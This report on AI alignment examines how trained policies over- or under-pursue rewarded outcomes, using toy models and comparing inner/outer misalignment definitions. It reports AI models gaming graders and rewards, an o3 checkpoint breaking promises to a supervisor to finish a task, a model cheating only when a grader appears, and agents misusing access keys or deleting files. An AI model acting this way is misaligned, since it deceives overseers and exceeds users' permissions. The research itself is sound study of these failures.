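# How trained policies depart from their reward, and whether excess optimisation is inner misalignment

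## What can a trained policy be compared with?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system acts, a program or a person gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers call the score the *reward* and the learned rule that maps situations to actions the *policy*. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and they now use it in the later stages of building large language models.

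A trained policy may pursue something its designers did not intend, or pursue the right thing to the wrong degree. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, usually sort such failures into two kinds. *Outer misalignment* is a gap between the training objective and what the designers wanted. *Inner misalignment* is a gap between what the policy pursues and the training objective. Writers disagree about which kind applies when a policy pursues a rewarded outcome further than anyone intended. They disagree partly because "too far" has no meaning until someone names the standard, and there are at least four standards to choose from.

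### A tank that should hold ten units

Suppose a controller on a farm puts x units of water in a tank every morning. The designers want ten units. With eight units, the crops get too little water, and with fourteen, the pump room floods. Ten units of water is the designers' *intended target*, which covers both the outcome and the amount. It is also a *bounded target*, meaning that there is a right amount and more than that is worthless or harmful.

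The designers need a formula for the training reward. One possibility is −(x − 10)², which peaks at ten and falls on either side. A hurried engineer might instead use x, which gives one point for each unit of water. Suppose the supply never delivers more than ten units during training. The mornings on which the controller is trained make up the *training distribution*. *Deployment* is the period of use after training, and here it begins with a new water main that can fill the tank to fourteen units.

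"Fill to ten" and "leave the valve open until the water stops" give the same level on every training morning. They earn the same reward under either formula, so the scores don't favour either one during training. Their results differ only when the new main opens.

### Four standards

Three comparisons are easy to confuse: the policy with the reward, the reward with the intention, and the policy with the intention. With the new main connected, they give different results, as follows.

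| Training reward | Level in deployment | Policy against reward | Reward against intention | Policy against intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(x − 10)² | 14 | 4 units over | match | 4 units over |
| x | 14 | match | reward has no upper limit | 4 units over |
| x | 10 | 4 units short | reward has no upper limit | match |

The first two cases look the same from the pump room. Someone who sees only the flood has compared the policy with the intention, and cannot tell whether the formula was bad or the policy departed from a good one. In the last case, the policy falls short of what the reward calls for, but the crops are fine because this departure happens to cancel the reward's departure from the intention. So we cannot tell whether a policy is safe just from how closely it fits its reward. The two departures can also compound. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which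 equates a misspecified goal with a failure of outer alignment, notes that a system can be given an imperfect goal and also generalise badly from it.

The fourth standard is the *full training objective*. Developers who train language models often optimise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a starting model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities:

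$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ the starting model, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Suppose the tank controller's starting model fills to six units on average, the trained policy fills to an average of m, both vary around their averages with a fixed standard deviation of one unit, and the supply is unlimited. The KL divergence is then (m − 6)²/2. With the reward −(x − 10)² and β = 2, the quantity to maximise is −(m − 10)² − 1 − (m − 6)², which peaks at m = 8.

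A controller that averages eight is therefore optimal under the full objective, but two units below both the reward's optimum and the intended value. One that averages ten would satisfy the designers, but is two units above the optimum of the full objective it was trained on. *Over-pursuit* and *under-pursuit* are always relative to a stated standard, and mean pursuing an outcome more or less strongly than that standard requires.

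### The 2019 definitions

The standard definitions of inner and outer alignment come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They first define an optimiser strictly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition depends on a system's internal process, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a design that worked was done by the human who made it.

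In machine learning, the training algorithm is the *base optimiser*, and the criterion it uses to select among systems is the *base objective*. The network it finds may itself run a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* (they take "mesa" as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the base objective directly, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results in training. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

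Their toy example is an agent that earns a point for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" are equivalent. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may competently head for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly elsewhere, and they divide pseudo-alignment into several kinds.

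It is less clear which of the four standards is the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues define it as whatever criterion the base optimiser uses to choose between systems, which would include a KL penalty. But they add that in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return, meaning the accumulated reward. For the controller that started from six units, the optimum is eight under the first reading and ten under the second. Deciding whether that controller is inner-misaligned therefore requires choosing between the two readings.

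### Definitions without an inner search

A controller might consist of a float and one rule, "if the float is below the mark, open the valve". It has no mesa-objective, so on the 2019 definitions the question of its inner alignment does not arise, even if it causes a flood. Hubinger and colleagues also offer a looser notion, the *behavioural objective*, which is the goal an ideal observer would infer from what a system does. They concede that even a bottle cap arguably has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap.

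Later papers found ways to judge goal-directedness from behaviour without counting bottle caps as goal-directed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. The formal definition compares two probability distributions over the agent's path τ. The first, p_agt(τ), averages over reward functions that a goal-directed agent might be pursuing, and the second, p_dev(τ), averages over fixed policies with no goal behind them. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the test reward is low and p_agt gives the observed paths a higher probability on average than p_dev does.

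Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the coin sat at the right-hand end of every training level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The reward had been correct throughout. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, go further and drop the structural assumption. They require only that a model's behaviour be consistent with some unintended goal, in a setting where it has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. The model needs no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. One of their experiments is close to the tank example, because the question is how much the agent should do. An agent earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them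 are standing, so the best policy is to chop fewer when trees are scarce. Early in training the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience fitted every goal from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. In most runs it cleared the forest and went through a long period of near-zero reward before it learned to chop less.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a definition that falls between the strict one and the behavioural ones. Its "internally-represented goals" include explicitly learned reward models and implicit representations that play a similar role.

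An experimenter can apply the behavioural definitions without opening up the network, but these definitions merge two of the four standards. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective", and Shah and colleagues define the intended goal by the scoring function. This does no harm in CoinRun, where the reward was right. But when the reward for the water tank is x, the level that earns the most reward differs from the level the designers want, so the analyst has no single intended level to compare the policy with.

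### High reward and the pursuit of reward

A policy can earn high reward without aiming at reward. A tank controller that follows the rule "fill to ten" earns full marks, though the rule doesn't refer to any score. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) builds a general argument on this point. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it gets lots of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. A reward-optimising tank controller would choose to tamper with the score log and leave the tank empty over filling the tank with the log switched off. Because the definition concerns choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

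Turner expects deep reinforcement learning not to produce such agents by default. He describes reward as a signal that strengthens the computations behind rewarded actions. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at those moments concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training won't have strengthened any plans to press it.

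One reply is that training selects for agents with high reward. Turner answers that it selects just as hard for whatever always accompanies reward in training. If an agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red thing around, training favours heading for red things as much as earning reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the animals it produced do not aim at it. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm adjusts the policy directly from reward without learning a model of how the world responds.

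The commenter who raised the main objection granted that learned policies are probably not pure optimisers of anything, but argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, because real reward signals track the task imperfectly. The commenter took the higher score as a strong reason, though not proof, to expect gradient descent to find that policy. Turner replied that this explains why the policy would score well but not how training would arrive at it, since an agent that influences its own experience may never try the actions that would teach it to seek reward. Another commenter found this odd, because an agent able to foresee that those actions would teach it to seek reward could also foresee the reward itself, and would go and get it.

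Much depends on how often reward and task diverge during training. If they never do, Turner is right that selection cannot favour one over the other. The objection looks much stronger if the grader makes regular mistakes that the system can anticipate. This condition fits language models better than maze-running agents, because language models have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts. The essay did not analyse pretrained models. Turner has since counted their prior knowledge as a reason to think reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

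Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model follows its grader or its developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the two kinds of model act identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, therefore changed what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they set a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

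A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second, that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Before any fine-tuning, the late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87%, so the second belief accounts for most of the difference between its two rates.

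That is good evidence, although from a single run, that beliefs about the grader steered this model's behaviour, and more strongly after more training. It does not show that the model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether as an end or as a means. Under the second belief, the late checkpoint usually gave up the task for the conduct it thought the grader rewards, which is the kind of choice relevant to Turner's definition. But that conduct was keeping a promise, which a model may do for other reasons, and the team suspects that the invented documents made honesty more salient in general.

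### Two terms with double meanings

"Reward hacking" can mean exploiting a flawed training reward, or cheating on a task set in the prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues for keeping the term for the first, which is a relation between a model, the reward it trained on and the reward its developers would have preferred. Nobody can diagnose it from the model's behaviour alone. From here on, the term has this narrower meaning of obtaining high training reward in a way the designers did not want. Reward hacking in this sense does not imply reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by the Apollo and OpenAI team, gives the example of a model that has learned a habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped and does so without ever reasoning about the reward process.

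"Overoptimisation" has two senses. In machine learning it usually means *proxy overoptimisation*: training pushes up an imperfect measure until the true objective stops improving and then falls. If the tank's reward came from a sensor that reads low, more training would first bring the water up towards ten units and then past it, while the score kept rising. In the other sense, the policy over-pursues rewarded outcomes. This overoptimisation is *unbiased* if the policy over-pursues every rewarded outcome in the same proportion, and *selective* if it over-pursues only some. It can happen even when the reward is correct. For example, a controller trained on −(x − 10)² over-pursues water if it fills the tank to fourteen units. In this report, "overoptimisation" is preceded by "proxy", "unbiased" or "selective" wherever the difference matters.

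## In what ways can a policy pursue an outcome too much or too little?

The tank controller had a single outcome to get right, but most trained systems affect many outcomes, and a policy can overdo one while it neglects another. The rows of this table separate *rewarded* outcomes from *unrewarded* ones. An outcome is rewarded if the training reward rises when the outcome occurs and everything else stays the same, and unrewarded otherwise. The columns show whether the policy over-pursues or under-pursues the outcome, relative to the amount the designers wanted.

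| | More than the designers wanted | Less than the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded outcome | A chat assistant piles on detail | A design program keeps proposing one of five equally good designs |
| Unrewarded outcome | A game agent runs to the end of the level when the coin is elsewhere | An agent finishes its tasks and neglects good conduct |

### A case for each cell

Developers often train chat models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the *reward model* learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to give answers that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this method, describes two results of overdoing it, which are proxy overoptimisation of the reward model's score and a chat model that becomes wordy, sycophantic or rigid without measurable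 reward hacking. Wordiness belongs in the top left cell if the reward model scores detailed answers higher and the designers wanted some detail, but less than they got.

A policy can also neglect outcomes that would earn the maximum reward. Suppose an engineer trains a program to propose bridge designs, and five designs tie for the highest reward. The program earns as much by always proposing the same design as by proposing all five in turn, so it loses no reward by ignoring the other four. But if the engineer wanted a range of options, the program proposes those four less often than intended. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to maximising expected return, and describes a KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning.

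When the coin was moved, the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues ran past it to the end of the level. The agent pursued reaching the end too much, because that outcome was unrewarded and nobody wanted it for its own sake.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a theoretical example of the remaining cell. Its model agents choose between an action that advances a task and an action that shows good conduct. In a sandbox, selection favours always taking the task action over every other policy. Outside the sandbox, people may reward the task in some generations and conduct in others. An agent that always takes the same action then leaves no copies in the first generation where people reward the other action.

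Deployed models show something similar, though it is harder to classify. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, AI systems working on difficult tasks sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to succeed. The essay speculates that they are trying to look as if they performed well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Relative to what their users want, such systems care too little about permissions. Outside observers can usually tell whether a system cares too much or too little about an outcome like this, but they haven't seen the training rewards, so they have to guess whether the outcome was rewarded.

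### Excess across several outcomes

A policy that pursues one rewarded outcome too much may or may not do the same with the others. Suppose a chat assistant is rewarded for worked examples and for caveats. After training, it might put both in nearly every answer, or it might put an example in nearly every answer and leave out caveats. A user would find either assistant excessive, but only the one that overuses both keeps the balance between examples and caveats.

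Overoptimisation is *unbiased* if the policy pursues every rewarded outcome more strongly than the designers intended, by the same factor. It is *selective* if the policy pursues some rewarded outcomes more strongly than intended and others as strongly as intended or less. These are working definitions, since no published source appears to use the two labels this way.

A policy with a ratio of four for examples and two for caveats fits neither definition, although we can describe it as doubling everything and then doubling examples again. The definition of unbiased overoptimisation also assumes that the reward weighs the outcomes as the designers would. Suppose the reward gives two points for an example and one for a caveat, while the designers care equally about both. A policy that scales up both reward weights by the same factor is unbiased relative to the reward, but it favours examples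 over caveats, which the designers didn't intend.

A policy can also pursue an outcome more strongly in some situations than in others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model cheated on other graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. A single number for how strongly this model pursues good grades would be misleading, because the strength depends on whether there appears to be a grader.

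*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* uses "over" and "under" differently, to describe how closely a learning algorithm fits a system's desires to its reward function. An over-sculpted system fits the reward so well that it exploits the reward's errors, for instance by kidnapping people's families to force them to give positive feedback. This system closely matches the reward, but relative to the intention it pursues positive feedback too much and the welfare of the people giving it far too little. Over-sculpting therefore doesn't correspond to any one cell of the table.

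### Too strong compared with what?

The numbers in a reward function don't provide a scale for measuring how strongly a policy pursues water, so they can't give meaning to the claim that it does so "four times too strongly". If one policy earns six points on average and another earns five, multiplying every reward by 100 raises those averages to 600 and 500, and the first policy is still ahead. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected reward by the same constant, so an ideal maximiser ranks policies in the same order and pursues water no more strongly than before.

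The multiplier starts to matter when choice is probabilistic. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of the action's long-run value divided by a temperature. With a temperature of one and two actions worth 1 and 0, it picks the better action about 73% of the time. If the engineer multiplies the rewards by four, that rises to 98%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for a fixed temperature, an agent's Boltzmann-rational policy determines its reward function except for two kinds of change, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which is multiplication by a constant. An observer can therefore recover the scale of the reward from the agent's choices, but only if they know the temperature, because doubling the rewards affects the choices in the same way as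 halving the temperature.

Scale also matters when something competes with the reward. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) divides the KL-penalised objective by a, the overall scale of the reward, which leaves only the ratio λ/a, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Quadrupling the reward therefore has the same effect as quartering the penalty. Any other competing objective would introduce a similar ratio. For example, if a farm pays for electricity as well as earning points for water, how long the pump runs depends on the exchange rate between the two.

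The wrong reward scale does harm when the target is bounded. Suppose the earlier tank controller, whose starting model filled to six units on average, has a reward of ax, where a is a multiplier on the water level x, and a penalty weight of one. The trained policy then maximises am − (m − 6)²/2, where m is its average level, so the best average is m = 6 + a. A multiplier of four gives the ten units the designers wanted. Doubling it to eight gives fourteen units, which floods the pump room. If the designers had wanted as much water as possible, doubling the multiplier would have done no harm.

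The results are different if the reward has a peak. An ideal maximiser of −(x − 10)² fills to ten whatever the multiplier. With the KL penalty and a penalty weight of two, the best average was eight. Multiplying the reward by ten raises that average to about 9.6, and larger multipliers bring it closer to ten but never past it. So a designer who writes the limit into the reward removes one way of overshooting, at least for a policy that reaches the optimum of its objective.

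### A model with three features

The effect of scale on several outcomes at once follows from a standard result about KL-penalised training. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Let π₀ be the reference model, r the reward, β > 0 the penalty weight and y an output. Define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each output by the exponential of its reward over β, then dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

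$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Substituting this definition into the full training objective gives, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the objective is highest only when π equals π\*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base policy, exponentially tilted by the reward.

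Now suppose that a chat assistant's answers differ in three yes/no features. A is 1 if the answer contains a worked example, B is 1 if it contains a caveat, and C is 1 if it opens with a greeting. The reward gives credit for A and B and ignores C. In the reference model each feature occurs half the time, independently of the others. Let the trained policy have the form

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{aA + bB + cC}$$

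Because the features are independent and the exponent is a sum, the distribution splits into three parts, one for each feature. The probability of a worked example is eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ), and the same formula with b or c gives the probability of a caveat or a greeting. The numbers a, b and c are the strengths used in the definitions of unbiased and selective overoptimisation.

Suppose the designers want a = b = 1 and c = 0. That is, they want examples and caveats in about 73% of answers, since not every question calls for one, and they are content with greetings at the reference rate. The last column of the table gives the average score if the reward is one point for an example and one for a caveat.

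| Policy | a, b, c | Example | Caveat | Greeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0, 0, 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Intended | 1, 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 1.462 |
| Unbiased excess | 4, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 1.964 |
| Selective excess | 4, 0, 0 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.482 |
| Over-pursuit of greetings | 1, 1, 2 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1.462 |
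| Under-pursuit of greetings | 1, 1, −2 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 1.462 |

The model is only an illustration, since real answers are not made of three independent switches and the strengths are invented. But it shows why someone who monitors training by its average score could miss most of these departures. Unbiased excess raises the score well above the intended policy's 1.462. Selective excess raises it only to 1.482, which would be hard to distinguish from the intended policy's score in noisy data, even though caveats have dropped back to their rate before training. Neither change in greetings affects the score.

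Whether the unbiased policy pursues examples and caveats too much or too little depends on the standard. Relative to the intention, it over-pursues them by a factor of four. Relative to the training reward alone, it slightly under-pursues them, because the highest-scoring policy would include both in every answer. Relative to the full training objective, the answer depends on β. With β = 1, the optimum is a = b = 1, and the policy overshoots it. With β = 0.25, the optimum is a = b = 4, and the policy matches it exactly.

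The full objective sets a standard for greetings, although the reward does not. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* notes that moving probability between outputs with equal rewards leaves the reward unchanged, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among them. Among answers that contain both an example and a caveat, half should open with a greeting, as in the reference model. If 88% do, the policy departs from both the full objective and the intention, even though it has lost no reward. An engineer can check this without deciding how many greetings would be ideal.

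*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) limits proxy overoptimisation to the regime where a rising proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Only some over-pursuit in this model fits that definition. If the designers grow less satisfied the further examples and caveats stray from 73%, raising a and b together fits it, because the score and the designers' satisfaction both rise up to a strength of one, and beyond one the score keeps rising while satisfaction falls. Too many greetings also make the answers worse, but they don't fit the definition because the score doesn't change.

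The working definitions have to use ratios of strengths, not of frequencies. Suppose the intended strengths are two for examples and one for caveats, giving frequencies of 88.1% and 73.1%. Multiplying both strengths by four raises the frequencies to 99.97% and 98.2%. The frequency of caveats has risen by a third and that of examples by only about an eighth, because examples had less room to rise. Someone comparing frequencies would conclude that the policy favours caveats, even though it has scaled up both strengths equally. Frequencies close to 100% also hide large differences in strength. In a thousand answers, a policy would leave out the example about eighteen times at a strength of four, and probably never at a strength of eight.

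The strengths a and b are properties of the policy, and they equal the reward weights divided by β only if training reaches the optimum of the full objective. *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects reading a reward as a utility function, and on that view a and b should not be read off the reward function. An analyst has to estimate them from behaviour, by comparing the odds of each feature in the trained policy with its odds in the reference model. If the odds of an example rise from 1 in the reference model to 54.6 in the trained policy, the strength is the natural logarithm of 54.6, which is about 4.

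### Outcomes that exclude or accompany one another

In the three-feature model, an answer can contain both an example and a caveat, so the policy can include one more often without including the other less often. Many outcomes, however, exclude each other. Suppose an answer can include code or a diagram, but not both, and the reference model chooses code, a diagram or neither with equal probability. The reward is two points for code, one for a diagram and zero for neither. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives code 66.5% of the time, a diagram 24.5% and neither 9%. If the engineer multiplies every reward by four, code rises to 98.2% and diagrams fall to 1.8%.

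The weight on diagrams has quadrupled, and diagrams have nearly disappeared. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which studies the loss of variety in image generators trained with reinforcement learning, gives the formula behind this. Relative to the highest-reward output y\*, the probability of any other output y is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y^*)} = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(y^*)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r(y^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

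The reward difference in the exponent is negative, so the exponential approaches zero as β does, and all the probability ends up on the single best output. The working definitions count this as unbiased overoptimisation because every strength has grown by the same factor, even though the frequencies change very unevenly. An analyst who sees one outcome crowd out the others therefore can't conclude that training gave the policy lopsided weights.

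If code and diagrams instead earned equal rewards, the exponential would equal one at every β, so the optimal policy would keep them in their original proportion. A trained policy may still lose variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when the reward only marks each output as valid or invalid and β is small, a policy that cannot represent the ideal distribution will collapse onto fewer and fewer valid outputs.

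A common complaint is that developers train models "too hard". The essay *we need to rl less* hypothesises that heavy optimisation for programming and other capabilities replaces a model's richer values with an obsession with completing its task. Unbiased excess alone would not do this, as in the three-feature model, where greetings stay at 50% however large a and b become. For the hypothesis to hold, rewarded outcomes must compete with unrewarded ones for the same answers or the same effort, or training must lower c by some other route.

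The opposite problem arises when outcomes tend to occur together. Suppose that in the reference model 90% of answers with an example open with a greeting, but only 10% of answers without one do. Each feature still occurs half the time overall. Now set a = 4 and c = 0, so that the policy pursues examples but not greetings. Greetings still rise to 88.6%, because most answers with an example open with one. In the independent version, raising greetings to 88.1% took a direct strength of c = 2.

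These two policies use greetings equally often, but reducing the pursuit of examples would make greetings less frequent only in the correlated case. The check on equal-reward answers can distinguish the two. If greetings only accompany examples, they will still appear in 90% of the answers that contain an example, as they did before training. If the policy pursues greetings directly, that share will have risen.

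Correlation matters more when the reward itself contains the unwanted feature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true component, which tracks whether an answer is acceptable, and a spurious component, which people's recorded preferences happen to favour. Training tilts the policy towards both, and the size of the extra tilt depends on how the spurious feature varies among equally acceptable answers. In one two-answer example, training lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Such a spurious feature belongs in the "rewarded" row of the table because that row depends on the training reward, even though no designer wanted the feature.

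### The same behaviour in a different cell

The word "unrewarded" covers several situations. Designers may leave greetings out of the reward because they don't care about them, or by oversight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* compares designers to King Midas, since what they specify often falls short of what they want. Designers may also dislike greetings and take a point off for each one.

Suppose that in all three situations the trained assistant greets the user half the time, and that β = 1. If the designers are indifferent to greetings, nothing is wrong. If they wanted greetings at a strength of one, or in 73% of answers, but forgot to include this in the reward, the assistant under-pursues greetings relative to their intention while matching the full training objective. If the reward deducts a point for greetings, the optimum is c = −1, or 27% of answers, and the assistant over-pursues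 greetings relative to that optimum. The remedies differ because an engineer would have to fix the oversight by adding the missing term to the reward, whereas the deduction is already there and the policy hasn't responded to it.

A reward that leaves out an outcome can still push a policy the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true return. They consider whether designers could get such a proxy by leaving terms out or by overlooking fine distinctions between roughly equivalent outcomes. Leaving terms out can fail if, for example, the reward mentions only code and the designers value diagrams more, because each diagram replaced by code then raises the proxy and lowers the true return.

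Coarse descriptions can also hide a departure. An analyst might record only whether an answer contains "an example or a caveat". The intended policy meets this description 92.8% of the time, the selective policy 99.1% and the unbiased one 99.97%. Both departures then look like over-pursuit of a single rewarded outcome, and the record doesn't show the missing caveats.

Negating even a precise description of a behaviour can move the behaviour to the diagonally opposite cell. The policy with a = 4 includes an example in 98.2% of answers when the designers wanted 73.1%, so it over-pursues a rewarded outcome. Equivalently, it leaves out the example in 1.8% of answers when the designers wanted 26.9%. Leaving out the example lowers the reward, so on this description the policy under-pursues an unrewarded outcome.

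For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, the training reward may not determine which row applies. Suppose a robot earns one point for reaching a door at the end of a ten-step corridor. An engineer adds a tenth of a point for every step towards the door and deducts a tenth for every step away. If future points count as much as present ones, this adds exactly one point in total to any route from the start to the door, however much the robot wanders. This is potential shaping, one of the two changes that leave a Boltzmann-rational policy the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the matching result for maximum-causal-entropy policies, which prefer randomness where it reduces reward only slightly. The robot behaves in exactly the same way after the engineer's change, even though steps towards the door are now rewarded and were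 not before.

An analyst can limit this freedom by fixing the list of outcomes before looking at the behaviour, preferably from the designers' account of what they wanted, and by recording the reward function in use. Without that list, two people could agree on every movement a robot made and still place it in different cells.

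## How do existing schemes classify these departures?

The four-cell table sorts departures by whether the reward covers an outcome and how strongly the policy pursues it. Other published classifications sort them by how the policy behaves in a new environment, how its goal relates to the training objective, what caused the departure, what the policy is pursuing, or how far training has gone. One departure can therefore have half a dozen labels, and most of them stay the same whether the policy overshoots by a little or a lot.

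### By behaviour

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts from a test in which researchers train a policy until it earns high reward, then move it to a different environment and watch what it does without further training. Ngo distinguishes four outcomes, and the water tank with its new main can illustrate all four.

If the controller opens and shuts the valve at random, it is incompetent, which Ngo calls a capability generalisation failure. If it fills the tank to ten units, it competently does what the designers want, so it is aligned. Filling the tank to fourteen units is competent but undesirable, and the label depends on the reward. If the reward is the tank's level, x, fourteen units gives a higher reward than ten, so the flood is an outer alignment failure. If the reward is −(x − 10)², fourteen units gives −16 and ten gives zero, so the same flood is an inner alignment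 failure, which Ngo equates with goal misgeneralisation.

In Ngo's scheme, then, whether a policy has failed depends on what its designers intended, and the kind of failure depends on the training reward. A controller trained on x that stops at ten units therefore counts as aligned, even though it gives up four points of reward. Ngo chose this rule deliberately, because otherwise a policy could be inner-misaligned and still aligned with human values overall. He treats reward tampering separately, because a controller that edits its own score log gets a high recorded score for conduct that the untampered formula would score low, so its failure is not clearly outer or inner.

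A commenter on the essay pointed out that "competent" is hard to define. It can't mean earning high reward or doing what the designers want, because a policy with a misgeneralised goal does neither. One reply suggested calling behaviour competent if it would score well on some reward function that we find reasonable. The word "reasonable" is needed because every policy, however erratic, is optimal for some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly the movements it makes.

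Shah and colleagues offer a more practical, provisional definition, in which a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, gets it to do the task well there. They illustrate the difference with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles, losing more and more reward. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of zero or one, so in this case the agent's competence made the result worse.

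To classify a policy under Ngo's four outcomes, someone must also score it in the new environment with the old reward function. That is easy if the environments are similar, as when a program trained to play Go against computers plays a human. It is harder after a large change. Suppose the tank controller moves to a farm with two tanks and puts ten units in each. It earns the maximum reward if the formula −(x − 10)² applies to each tank, but −100 if it applies to the total. Its classification therefore depends on which reading the analyst picks.

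Shah and colleagues also describe a scheme from Ortega and colleagues that compares three objectives. The *ideal objective* is the one the designers have in mind, the *design objective* is the one they use to build the system, and the *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does. Outer misalignment is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. If the controller trained on x floods the pump room, the ideal objective is "ten units", while the design and revealed objectives are both "as much water as possible", so the misalignment is outer.

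An analyst has to know what the system was trained on to locate the gap. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If OpenAI trained it mostly on innocent questions, it may have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would make the misalignment inner. But OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one, which would make the misalignment outer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy, so Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

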